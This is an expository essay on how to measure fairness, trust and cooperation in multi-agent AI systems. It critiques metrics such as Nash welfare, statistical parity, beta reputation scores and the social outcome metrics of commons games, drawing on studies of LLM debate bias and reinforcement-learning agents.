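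Prioritarians think that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but they do not object to inequality itself. Nash welfare reflects this view because a small gain for an agent with 4 units raises it 2.5 times as much as the same gain for an agent with 10. It therefore ranks B first and D last.

A further question is how much priority the worse-off should get. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the handicapped child would receive special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other would from the city. Nagel calls choosing the city egalitarian, but he also says that helping the handicapped child is more urgent. A prioritarian could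 say the same without caring about the gap between the children.

Suppose the healthy child's wellbeing would be 20 in the city and 30 in the suburb, and the second child's would be 6 in the city and 5 in the suburb. The suburb scores better on total wellbeing and Nash welfare, while the city scores better on maximin and the Gini index. A prioritarian who gives the second child more weight than Nash welfare does could also choose the city.

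Sufficientarians think what matters is whether everyone has enough. If 10 units are enough, everyone in A and B has enough, as do two agents in C and none in D. If the threshold rises to 11, everyone in B still has enough, but nobody in A does. A sufficientarian metric therefore needs a good reason for its threshold. A foraging simulation may provide one, because agents need a certain amount of food to survive, but a count of reward points usually won't. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority or what?*, responds to the view that we should care about sufficiency instead of equality or priority, and argues that priority is no substitute for equality either.

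### Anonymity

Swapping the returns in C, so that the agent with 16 units gets 4 and the agent with 4 gets 16, changes none of the four scores. A formula with this property is anonymous. Anonymity has an obvious moral appeal, since nobody's interests count for more merely because of who they are. It also prevents designers from favouring particular agents through the formula.

But an anonymous formula ignores morally relevant facts about who gets what, such as whether the agent with 4 units needed 3 or 10, and whether it had worked for them or done nothing. It also ignores how each agent came by its share, which the philosopher Robert Nozick thought decisive. Researchers can build some of these facts into what they count, for example by measuring how much of each agent's need is met, as Chaki and colleagues do for patients.

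Discrimination is harder to capture this way. Suppose two of the agents in C are red and two are blue. If the red agents have 16 and 12 and the blue agents have 8 and 4, the group averages are 14 and 6. If the red agents have 16 and 4 and the blue agents have 12 and 8, both averages are 10. All four scores are the same in both cases.

A metric can give up anonymity by giving agents different weights. Chaki and colleagues do this in their "prioritarian" metric, which multiplies each patient's result by a weight for social disadvantage. A refugee child has a weight of 0.952, and an upper-class white patient of 56 has a weight of 0.625. The metric differs from Parfit's view because the weights come from fixed demographic categories and do not fall as a patient's situation improves. It also multiplies by the chance of survival. If the child had a 20% chance and the older patient a 90% chance,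 meeting the child's needs would add 0.19 to the total and meeting the older patient's would add 0.56.

### Comparing groups

A metric can also give up anonymity by comparing groups directly. In *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that earlier research on fairness among agents does not distinguish agents who may be particularly disadvantaged. They define a protected attribute as a characteristic that should not disadvantage an agent in its expected reward, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. In their example, AI-driven cars on a road network plan routes better than human drivers. If being human-driven is a protected attribute, the city might have to compensate human drivers, perhaps with dedicated lanes.

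La Malfa and colleagues adapt three criteria from research on fair algorithms:

- **Demographic parity:** two agents that differ only in the protected attribute have the same expected reward.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** each agent's expected reward stays the same in an otherwise identical system where agents with the protected attribute lack it and the others have it.
- **Conditional statistical parity:** demographic parity holds among agents that share a legitimate factor, such as a certain range of speeds.

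They offer these definitions as a first step and leave experiments for later. A system can meet each criterion without being fair in the intended sense, so their details need care.

Under demographic parity, researchers compare a human-driven car only with AI-driven cars that match it in every other attribute. If every AI-driven car has a route planner and no human-driven car does, and the model lists the planner as an attribute, there are no matching pairs and the system satisfies the criterion automatically. To measure the size of a violation, La Malfa and colleagues add up the differences within matching pairs, keeping their signs. If slow human-driven cars get 5 points less than their AI-driven counterparts and fast ones get 5 points more, the sum is 0 despite two violations. Adding up the absolute differences would fix this.

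Every system passes the formal test for counterfactual fairness. The definition changes the agents' attributes but keeps their available actions, decision rules and reward functions, along with the starting state and the rules of the environment. None of these depends on the attribute in the model, so changing it can't change an agent's expected reward. The criterion becomes useful if the environment responds to the attribute, for instance if traffic lights favour AI-driven cars. Researchers would also have to decide whether to change a car's route-planning ability when they change its driver. If they keep the ability fixed, they remove the disadvantage that motivated the example.

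All of these criteria require someone to choose the groups. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, treats both the choice of groups and why differences between them matter as normative questions. In a simulation, designers could report parity between red and blue agents while newcomers do much worse than established agents.

### Why statistical criteria of fairness conflict

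Many agents make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Researchers have proposed statistical criteria for judging whether such predictions are fair to different groups, and some of these criteria conflict.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

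*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that both sides were appealing to reasonable criteria that usually can't all hold at once. Calibration within groups requires that, of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive, meaning they have the property the score predicts. Balance for the positive class requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who turn out negative.

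A short calculation shows the conflict. Let *b* be a group's base rate, the fraction of its members who are positive. Let *y* be the average score of positive people and *x* the average score of negative people. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

*b* = *b* × *y* + (1 − *b*) × *x*

Rearranging gives *x* = (1 − *y*) × *b* / (1 − *b*). If the two balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same for both groups. Suppose one group has a base rate of 50% and the other 20%. Then *x* must equal both 1 − *y* and (1 − *y*)/4, which is possible only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning the predictions are perfect. So the three criteria can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the criteria can hold approximately only if one of these cases nearly holds.

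Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result about tools that predict reoffending. Take two groups of 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. Suppose that in each group, a tool labels 80% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. It then wrongly labels 10 of the 50 non-reoffenders in the first group and 4 of the 80 in the second. The false positive rates are therefore 20% and 5%, even though the other two rates are the same for both groups.

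Researchers have since looked for fairness criteria that can be satisfied together. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that calibration is compatible with only one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker criterion than calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equal false positive and false negative rates in nontrivial cases.

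These theorems cover predictions that can turn out right or wrong. They do not show that a population can't share food fairly, because there may be no correct answer about each agent to check its share against.

The philosopher Brian Hedden questions whether the conflict reveals a moral dilemma. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he examines eleven criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, he imagines people who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each coin's chance and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

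Suppose everyone in two rooms flips a coin. In one room, ten people have a 90% chance of heads and ten have a 10% chance. In the other, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. We would expect ten people in each room to get heads. Of the people who get tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, even though it treats every coin the same way and makes the best possible predictions. It could satisfy all three of the criteria that Kleinberg and colleagues study by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but it would hardly be fairer if it ignored the differences between the coins.

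People don't carry labels showing their true chance of repaying a loan. Somebody decides which facts to collect, and the data may be worse for one group than another, so unequal error rates could reveal a real injustice. Hedden argues that violating a criterion is not itself unfairness and does not entail it, but may be evidence of it. For most of these criteria, his argument therefore counts against the identity reading but leaves the evidence reading open.

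### Bias that appears in the group

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, found that for some financial predictions, a group's fairness can't be predicted from its members, so testing each agent separately isn't enough. They used ten language models from five companies to build 20 systems, each with three different models. Twelve systems predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether bank customers were a high credit risk.

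The models in each system debated for up to five rounds, until they agreed. In one format, they read and refined one another's answers from the start, while in the other they first wrote independent drafts. Madigan and colleagues then compared results for men and women. One of their measures of bias is the absolute difference in accuracy between the two. These are three of the systems that predicted income:

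| Models in the system | Bias of each model alone | Bias with shared answers | Bias with independent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The system with Mistral Nemo was more biased than any of its members, while the one with Gemini 2.5 Flash was less biased than any of its members. Across all the systems, debate usually narrowed the accuracy gap slightly, with a median fall of about 3% for income and 8% for credit risk compared with a single member. But in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit risk, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. For precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, the median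 gap grew, and in the most extreme income comparisons the gap was about ten times as large.

These figures support testing the whole system, but they need careful interpretation. The income test covered 488 people, so a rise from 0.115 to 0.133 could come from different predictions for fewer than ten of them. A tenfold increase may also start from a very small gap. Accuracy gaps can also reflect base rates, meaning how common high incomes are in each group. If 10% of women and 30% of men earned over $50,000, a model that always predicted no would be 90% accurate for women and 70% accurate for men.

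Madigan and colleagues conclude that the bias cannot be traced to individual agents, but their comparison shows only that the members' separate scores do not predict the group's score. What individual members did could still explain the bias, since the debate records might show that one confident model persuaded the others. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a general mechanism in which a group shifts suddenly to a shared bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the models' initial bias and on randomness in their answers.

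Chaki and colleagues make the more hopeful claim that debate can produce fair allocations that neither agent would have reached alone, but their scores support only a weaker claim. When an agent with Rawlsian documents debated one instructed to discriminate, the two did not converge on a fair answer. On average, the worst-off patient had 59% of their needs met in the Rawlsian agent's final proposal and 6% in the other agent's.

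A gap between groups can also grow either because one group gains or because the other loses. In *Examining Agents’ Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prompt individual agents to favour one group and measure the effect on the whole system. Their metric separates gains for the favoured group from losses for the other. This distinction is useful given the levelling-down objection, because the two cases may call for different responses.

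### How agents treat one another

Agents can receive equal shares and still be treated with contempt. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes measuring how agents communicate as well as what they receive. She adapts two ideas from workplace research. Interpersonal fairness means treating others with respect, and informational fairness means giving them clear, honest and adequate explanations. A language model rates each on a scale from 1 to 5.

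For a whole population, Binkyte weights the two ratings equally by default, adds up what each agent receives over its interactions and averages the result across agents. Like total return, an average can hide one agent's bad treatment. If three agents receive ratings of 5 and the fourth receives 1, the average is 4, the same as if all four had received 4.

Binkyte tested the idea with two GPT-4 agents dividing ten tokens. One proposed a split of 5–5, 6–4 or 7–3, in a respectful or dismissive tone and with a clear or vague explanation. The other rated the proposal and accepted or rejected it. Half the negotiations were collaborative and half competitive. Binkyte ran each of the 24 conditions five times.

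The collaborating agents mostly accepted equal splits whatever the tone, but they accepted 6–4 only when the proposal was both respectful and well explained. Agents almost always rejected 7–3. One agent rejected an equal split because of the proposal's condescending tone, even though it had rated the explanation 4 out of 5. The split was still the best predictor of acceptance, followed by tone in collaborative negotiations and explanation in competitive ones.

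The responding agent was instructed to assess tone and explanation before deciding, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would consider either without prompting. Binkyte presents it as a proof of concept and does not claim that the agents feel slighted. She treats fairness in such systems as a property of behaviour, which makes it measurable but leaves open why it matters when no person is involved. Rude agents could make cooperation break down. In her example, an agent in a disaster-relief system rejects an urgent request because it came without an explanation. Disrespectful agents can also directly wrong people who work alongside them.

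Agents can also treat groups differently. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) gave language models personas with different social identities and had them solve problems and persuade one another. Agents conformed more to others with the same persona, and they treated personas from historically advantaged groups, such as men and white people, as less trustworthy. An equality score for the final rewards could miss both patterns.

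Binkyte suggests combining ratings of treatment with measures of outcomes and procedures in a composite index. Someone has to decide how much respect can make up for a given shortage of food. If treatment and equality each counted for half, on scales from 0 to 1, a society scoring 1 for treatment and 0.6 for equality would tie with one scoring 0.8 on both.

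## Measuring trust, and telling it apart from trustworthiness

The reported average trust in the invented society is 4.6 out of 5. Whether this is a good result depends on whether the agents deserve one another's trust. Trust is an agent's attitude toward a partner it relies on, while trustworthiness is a quality of the partner, so agents can trust one another highly even when they are not very trustworthy.

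### Trust as a probability

Researchers often treat trust as a subjective probability, meaning one agent's estimate of how likely a partner is to do what it promised. A well-known formula comes from the beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002:

trust = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2)

Here *kept* and *broken* are the numbers of promises the partner has kept and broken so far. With no record, trust is 0.5. A partner that has kept 18 promises and broken 2 gets 19/22, or about 0.86. This is a little below its record of 90% because the formula starts by treating every rate of promise-keeping as equally likely, and 20 promises only partly outweigh that assumption. After 180 kept promises and 20 broken ones, trust would be about 0.90.

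The score does not show how much evidence supports it. A partner that has kept 189 promises and broken 29 also gets 0.86. But the standard deviation of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 0.02 for that partner and 0.07 for the one with 20 promises.

An agent with too little experience of a partner can also use other agents' opinions. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) explains that the agent can rely on these opinions more or less depending on what it thinks of the agents who give them. Suppose another agent reports that the partner with 18 kept promises and 2 broken ones has also kept 6 and broken 4 elsewhere. Adding these to the record lowers trust from 0.86 to 0.78. Counting the report at half weight, perhaps because its source is unreliable, gives 0.81.

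Old evidence can keep trust high after a partner's behaviour changes. If the same partner starts keeping only half its promises, trust is still 0.69 after 20 more promises. Halving the weight of the older record would lower it to about 0.63, which is still above the partner's new rate of 0.5.

### When average trust hides broken promises

Imagine two populations in which every agent trusts every other at 0.86. In the reliable population, agents keep 86% of their promises. In the declining population, agents built up the same records but now keep only 50% of their promises, and nobody has updated their trust estimates yet.

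| Population | Average trust | Promises kept now | Difference | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.86 | 86% | 0 | 0.12 |
| Declining | 0.86 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Unlike average trust, a calibration measure can tell the two populations apart, because it compares trust with what partners do. The simplest one is the difference between average trust and the share of promises kept. Another is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between trust and outcome, where a kept promise is 1 and a broken one is 0. Even the reliable population has some mean squared error, since nobody can know in advance which promises its members will break.

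Comparing only average trust with average promise-keeping can still mislead. Suppose half the agents in a population are trusted at 1.00 and the other half at 0.72. If the fully trusted agents keep 72% of their promises and the others keep all of theirs, both averages are 0.86, even though agents place more trust in the less reliable partners. To detect this, researchers need to group partners by how much others trust them and compare trust with promise-keeping within each group. In this example, the two differ by 0.28 in each group.

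Well-calibrated trust does not make a population trustworthy. If agents keep 10% of their promises and trust one another at 0.10, their estimates are perfect even though they behave terribly. An assessor therefore also needs to measure the share of promises kept. That share may cover too few cases, because agents that distrust a partner may avoid dealing with it, leaving no outcomes to record.

The invented society's average rating of 4.6 out of 5 is harder to check because it is not a probability. The society's designers could still check whether agents with higher ratings keep more of their promises.

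### What a probability leaves out

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed but would not have betrayed them. On Baier's account, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which leaves one open to betrayal.

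The beta formula can't capture this distinction, because a friend and a train service with equally good records would get the same score. If software agents have no goodwill, they can only rely on one another, and their scores estimate reliability. Such estimates are useful, but calling them trust suggests a moral relationship that nobody has shown to exist.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who developed a cognitive theory of trust, object that a single probability merges several beliefs. On their account, an agent trusts a partner with a particular task that serves the agent's own goal. The agent believes that the partner is able and willing to do the task and that circumstances will allow it, and these beliefs can lead the agent to delegate. Separating the beliefs matters when something goes wrong. An honest courier might deliver only half the parcels because of an unreliable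 bicycle, while another with a good van delivers half and steals the rest. Their delivery rates are the same, but better equipment would improve only the first courier's.

Mariarosaria Taddeo, writing about trust between artificial agents, treats trust as a property of other relations, such as buying or delegating. An agent that delegates a task with trust relies on the other agent's trustworthiness and saves effort by not supervising it. It judges that trustworthiness by how often the other agent has succeeded at similar tasks. This account requires no feelings or goodwill, so it suits software better than Baier's does. It also suggests measuring trust by how often agents check one another's work. But agents might check less because their trust is well founded or because they are careless, so researchers would again need to know how the work turned out.

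### Trust between wrongdoers

A burglar can trust a lookout who has never missed a police car. The lookout is competent, willing and loyal, and would get a high score under the beta formula. Baier recognised that trusting relationships can serve immoral ends and that it can be right to break them up.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "infraethics" for the expectations, attitudes and practices, such as trust, that help people act morally but are not themselves morally good. He compares infraethics to pipes, which can improve the flow of water but not its quality, and points out that a society of fanatical Nazis could have high levels of trust. More trust would help burglars rob people as well as help rescue workers save them.

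This is a serious problem for the component reading of a trust score. If two gangs differ only in how much their members trust each other, the one with more trust may well do more harm. As with cooperation, a defender could count only trust that serves acceptable ends, but we can't tell from average trust what ends it serves.

There is still good reason to pay attention to trust. *Trust and Cooperation*, an essay from the University of Michigan, describes ethics as an evolved body of cultural knowledge that encourages people to act in ways that promote their society's welfare, with trust and cooperation playing key roles. If that is right, a collapse of trust could be an important warning sign, even though high trust does not prove that a society is ethical. The burglars are not a counterexample to this account, because the society whose welfare matters includes their victims.

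### Whether reputation makes a market fairer

Trust might also improve a population by making it fairer. Wierzbicki and Nielek (2011), in *Fairness Emergence in Reputation Systems*, tested a version of this idea in simulated online auctions, asking whether sharing reports about agents' conduct would make the distribution of gains fairer without a central authority enforcing it.

Wierzbicki and Nielek's simpler simulation had 1,500 agents, of which 1,050 were "fair" and never cheated, and 450 were "unfair" and cheated at random 20% of the time. An agent looking for a partner usually considered three random candidates and picked the one with the best reputation, measured as the share of its reports that were positive. Fair agents refused to deal with any agent whose reputation was below 0.45. The payoffs followed a prisoner's dilemma, and each setting was run 50 times.

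They measured fairness among the fair agents only, using the area below a Lorenz curve. This curve plots the running total of the agents' gains, from worst-off to best-off. If four agents have 4, 8, 12 and 16 units, the running totals are 4, 12, 24 and 40, and the area below a curve drawn from zero is 60. For a fixed number of agents, the area is proportional to the total multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index. Wierzbicki and Nielek preferred the area to the Gini index because levelling down does not improve it. However, the values they report lie between 0 and 1, so they must have rescaled the area. If they divided it by the total, this advantage disappears, and readers need to check the separate figures for total gains.

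Without the reputation system, the fairness measure settled at a little over half the value it reached with the system. When agents had several candidates to choose from, fairness also increased as they reported cheating more often, but extra reports made no significant difference when there was just one candidate. As reporting increased, fair agents gained and unfair ones lost, so the total gains of all 1,500 agents stayed about the same and did not show the effect of the reports.

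A more realistic simulation used six months of records from the largest Polish auction site to determine when sellers were active. As buyers reported cheating more often, gains became more equal among buyers, but not significantly so among fair sellers. Wierzbicki and Nielek attribute the result for sellers to the lack of dishonest buyers in the simulation. The effect depended on unfair sellers cheating at least half the time, and on the system having some information about each seller before the measurement began.

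The effect was no longer statistically significant when unfair sellers cheated only a selected minority, such as inexperienced buyers. Suppose a seller cheats all 10 newcomers among its 100 customers and treats the rest honestly. If everyone reports accurately, its reputation is 0.90. That is correct for its customers as a whole, but a newcomer who relies on it will be cheated. In the simulation, this discrimination lowered the fairness measure for buyers from 0.85 to 0.78, while their total gains hardly changed.

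Wierzbicki and Nielek conclude that fairness can emerge in a society with enough mutual trust. But their results more directly support the claim that fairness improves when agents have accurate information about one another and can act on it. More reports of cheating made the market fairer by lowering the reputations of unfair agents. A designer who wanted to raise average trust could suppress those reports instead.

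### Trust as a control signal

*In Trust We Survive* presents a method called Emergent Trust Learning, in which each agent has a trust value between −1 and 1. The agent updates it after every step:

change in trust = *α* × support − *β* × dissatisfaction + *γ* × (long-term trust − current trust)

Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was for the agent, and dissatisfaction measures harm, risk or apparent unfairness. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set the weight of each part. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and that an agent has current trust of 0.4, long-term trust of 0.5, support of 0.8 and dissatisfaction of 0.1. Its trust then rises by 0.16 − 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.14, to 0.54. Once trust is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, the agent tends to use what it has learned. Otherwise it experiments more.

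In one test, four agents live on different floors of a tower. A platform carrying four units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent can eat up to two units. Their positions change at random after every round. Agents receive a reward for eating and a penalty for starving, but no reward for leaving food to others. The agents with the trust mechanism had a success rate above 90%, while two standard learning methods did not reach stable cooperation. When the researchers forced the agents to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, their success rate recovered to over 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

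These results are useful, but the trust value is a control signal, not a moral attitude. The researchers call the method a "trust-based control algorithm". It uses only each agent's local observations and own rewards, and does not need to identify other agents. In the tower, agents can infer trust from how much food reaches them. An agent on the top floor always finds four units, so its trust could rise even though nobody has left anything for it. Anyone who wants to call the resulting society ethical would do better to cite its survival rate, since survival matters regardless of the agents' trust values.

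The success rate in the method's prisoner's dilemma test needs similar care because it doesn't distinguish mutual cooperation from exploitation. A strategy succeeds against an opponent if it averages more than 2.5 points per round. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points, but defecting against a cooperator earns 5, so a strategy could also succeed by exploiting an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers separately report that much of their agents' reward against cooperative opponents came from mutual cooperation.

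In *The triad of identity, trust and responsibility in multi-agent systems*, Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026) give trust a component that looks more like a moral attitude. Their agents can include others' welfare in their decisions through an "elastic sense of identity". Trust then combines components based on identity, experience and reputation. If researchers publish only the combined score, readers can't tell whether agents trust one another because they identify with their partners or because those partners have good records.

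### Trust inferred from votes

Sometimes the agents have no trust value, and researchers infer trust from their behaviour. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), language models wrote laws for four scenarios about regulating AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, defended it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The author of a winning proposal received 10 points, and agents received 5 points each for a tie. Some groups contained ten different models, and others contained five copies of the same model.

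Hota and Jokinen say they measure trust through voting patterns, but none of their nine metrics is called trust. The closest is a reciprocity index, which measures how often agents vote for those who voted for them in the previous round. It averaged 0.16 in the mixed groups and 0.45 in the groups of identical models. Group size accounts for part of the difference, because an agent choosing at random among all the proposals would return a vote 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five.

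An agent might return a vote because it trusts the other agent, but it might also like the proposal or hope for another vote in return. An agent that votes for itself might distrust the others, or it might want a safe reward, since each agent receives 5 points if they all vote for themselves. The trust in this experiment is therefore an interpretation of votes, not a moral attitude or a control signal that anyone has identified in the agents.

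Researchers could test that interpretation by keeping the proposals the same and changing only what an agent knows about their authors. If the agent stopped supporting an author with a history of broken promises, trust would be a more plausible explanation. Hota and Jokinen do not claim that the models understand law, and they warn that treating the models as if they think like people can give their rules unwarranted authority. They add that a successful coalition does not guarantee sound legal interpretation.

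### Trust based on ethical judgement

The French research project Ethicaa instead had agents decide whether to trust others by judging the ethics of their actions. It built on *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier. Each agent has moral rules, which classify actions as moral or immoral, and ethical principles, which say how to weigh morality against what is possible and desirable. It uses these to work out which actions are right in a given situation, then checks whether another agent's action is among them.

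The judging agent keeps a score for each of the others:

ethical score = weight of actions judged right / weight of all actions judged

If 18 of a partner's 20 actions were right and all have equal weight, its score is 0.90. The calculation resembles the one for reputation but counts right actions instead of kept promises, so a loyal lookout could have an excellent reputation and an ethical score close to zero. In the project's test, Boissier and colleagues classed scores below 0.4 as improper and scores of 0.6 or more as congruent with the judge's standards. The judge trusted an agent if its score reached a chosen level. A judge can also trust an agent only on some matters, such as honesty, and a judge that gives recent actions more weight is more forgiving of past wrongs.

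The verdict depends on which beliefs the judge uses. In one example, an agent called Robin Hood sees Little John give money to Peter. Robin Hood judges this unethical by his own beliefs but ethical by Little John's, because Little John believes Peter is poor. A low score may therefore reflect a disagreement about the facts rather than a difference in values.

Boissier and colleagues tested the system in a simulated asset market, where agents judged one another's trades partly by their environmental effects. Agents with the same ethics as the judge kept similar scores. Some other traders placed random orders without ethical reasoning. A few of these had a constant score of 0 because the assets they traded left them unable to do anything the judge considered moral, or a constant score of 1 because they could do nothing it considered immoral. An agent trading at random could therefore get a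 perfect score. The model measures whether actions conform to an ethical standard and does not take intentions into account.

Each agent also judges others by its own values. Robin Hood's Merry Men accept stealing from the rich, while the Sheriff of Nottingham's soldiers consider all stealing immoral. Each group could have high average trust among its own members and little trust in the other group. This kind of trust has more moral content than a record of kept promises, but its average mainly measures how well agents live up to one another's values, so the Merry Men's score would be just as high if their values were wrong.

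## Measuring cooperation, and asking who pays for it

Agents in the invented society helped one another in 90% of their encounters. This could be because every agent occasionally goes without help or, if all hundred agents need help equally often, because ten never get any and the other ninety always do. The figure also leaves out anyone outside those encounters, such as the villagers whose food the agents may be sharing.

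### The usual measures

The simplest measure of cooperation is the number of cooperative actions divided by the number of opportunities to cooperate. Deciding which actions are cooperative is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has two options. It is much harder when agents move around a landscape and the effects of an action take hundreds of steps to appear. Picking an apple may be harmless if there are plenty nearby but ruinous if it is the last one.

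In such settings, researchers usually measure results instead. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced four "social outcome metrics" for a simulated commons, a shared resource that anyone can use and that overuse can destroy. Efficiency is total return per time step, and equality is 1 minus the Gini index. The other two are:

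- **Sustainability:** *S* = (*t*¹ + *t*² + … + *tᴺ*) / *N*, where *tⁱ* is the average time step at which agent *i* collects a reward
- **Peace:** *P* = (*N* × *T* − *D*) / *T*, where *D* is the total number of steps that agents spend out of the game because another agent has attacked them

Perolat and colleagues average each metric over many episodes. If agents gather food at a steady rate through an episode of 1,000 steps, *S* is about 500. If they strip the land bare in the first 200 steps, *S* is about 100. But if they waited until step 900 and then stripped the land, *S* would be about 950, so *S* can be high even when no food is left at the end.

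Peace (*P*) is the average number of agents still in the game. With twelve agents and 40 attacks that each remove one agent for 25 steps, *D* is 1,000 and *P* is 11. The score would be the same if all 40 attacks hit one agent, which would then miss the whole episode.

### A commons that recovers through conflict

Perolat and colleagues designed a game in which agents collect apples on a grid. The chance that an apple grows back in a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance is 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An agent gains by picking quickly, but a patch that loses all its apples stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Firing earns no reward, and an agent that is hit loses only that time.

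Each agent learned separately through deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each action. The agents could observe only the area around them and received rewards only for their own apples. Nobody programmed them to share, show restraint or punish greed.

Their behaviour went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, which the researchers call "naïvety", agents picked the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam. Apples stayed plentiful and peace increased. In the next phase, "tragedy", the agents had become so good at harvesting that they ran out of apples about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

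From about episode 1,500, in the phase called "maturity", efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels. Peace fell steadily over the same period. Agents had learned to remove one another with the beam, so fewer of them were harvesting at any time and the apples could regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

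The agents had learned to keep one another away from the food, which could look like restraint to someone who checked only efficiency and sustainability. The agents that were out of the game bore the loss. In a version where only one of twelve agents could use the beam, that agent defended a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, which mostly exhausted the rest of the map. When all the agents could use the beam, walls that made territory easier to defend also led to greater inequality.

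A high peace score would not have reliably indicated a good outcome for the group either. Perolat and colleagues estimated how well agents would do if each had to choose between a trained policy that used the beam and one that did not. Using the beam always gave the individual a higher return, so self-interested agents would all choose it. The average return was highest when seven agents did not use the beam and the others did, so among these policies, the group did worse under both complete peace and universal conflict.

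Perolat and colleagues say that in systems like this one, where agents' interests partly conflict, there is "no scalar metric" (no single number) "that can adequately track the state of the system". Their results support this, since efficiency was high in both the first and third phases although the agents behaved very differently. A utilitarian could reply that only the total matters morally, so an ethical score need not track anything else. That reply defends using the total as a moral standard, but not as a description of how cooperatively the agents behave.

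### When one agent gathers nothing

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used the total this way in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested whether agents became more cooperative when given an extra reward for influencing what others did. One of their two games, Harvest, is a similar apple-picking commons with five agents. Because long-term strategies make it hard to label individual actions as cooperative, they measured collective reward, which they said gives a "clear signal" of how well agents have learned to cooperate.

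Some runs of Harvest produced a very high collective reward because one of the five agents had failed to learn and collected no apples. With one fewer competitor, the other four found it easier to harvest sustainably, even if they had not become any more cooperative. Jaques and colleagues call this a spurious solution and, following earlier research on the game, removed every run in which it occurred.

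Removing the runs was reasonable in a study of whether agents can learn to cooperate. But the researchers had to look at each agent's apples to find the problem, and a reader who saw only the total would have thought these runs were the best.

Jaques and colleagues also offer an alternative measure, collective reward multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index, and their method still came out ahead on it. This adjustment lowers the score of a run in which one agent collects nothing, but such a run can still score higher than an equal one. In an invented example, five agents collect 100 apples each in one run, while in another run four agents collect 160 each and the fifth collects none. The totals are 500 and 640. The second run has a Gini index of 0.2, so its adjusted score is 512, compared with 500 for the first.

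In their other game, Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and no agent can harvest while it is cleaning. Jaques and colleagues trained some agents to value the group's reward as well as their own. The group's total reward rose, but equality was extremely low. In every setting they tried, groups with a total above 20 had at least one agent with a return of zero or less. A plausible explanation is that some agents cleaned while others ate. In a human workplace, we would want to know whether the cleaners had agreed to this and whether they were compensated.

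### Price-fixing as perfect cooperation

So far, the agents who lost out from cooperation were members of the population, so examining individual returns could reveal their losses. Losses to someone outside the population are easier to miss.

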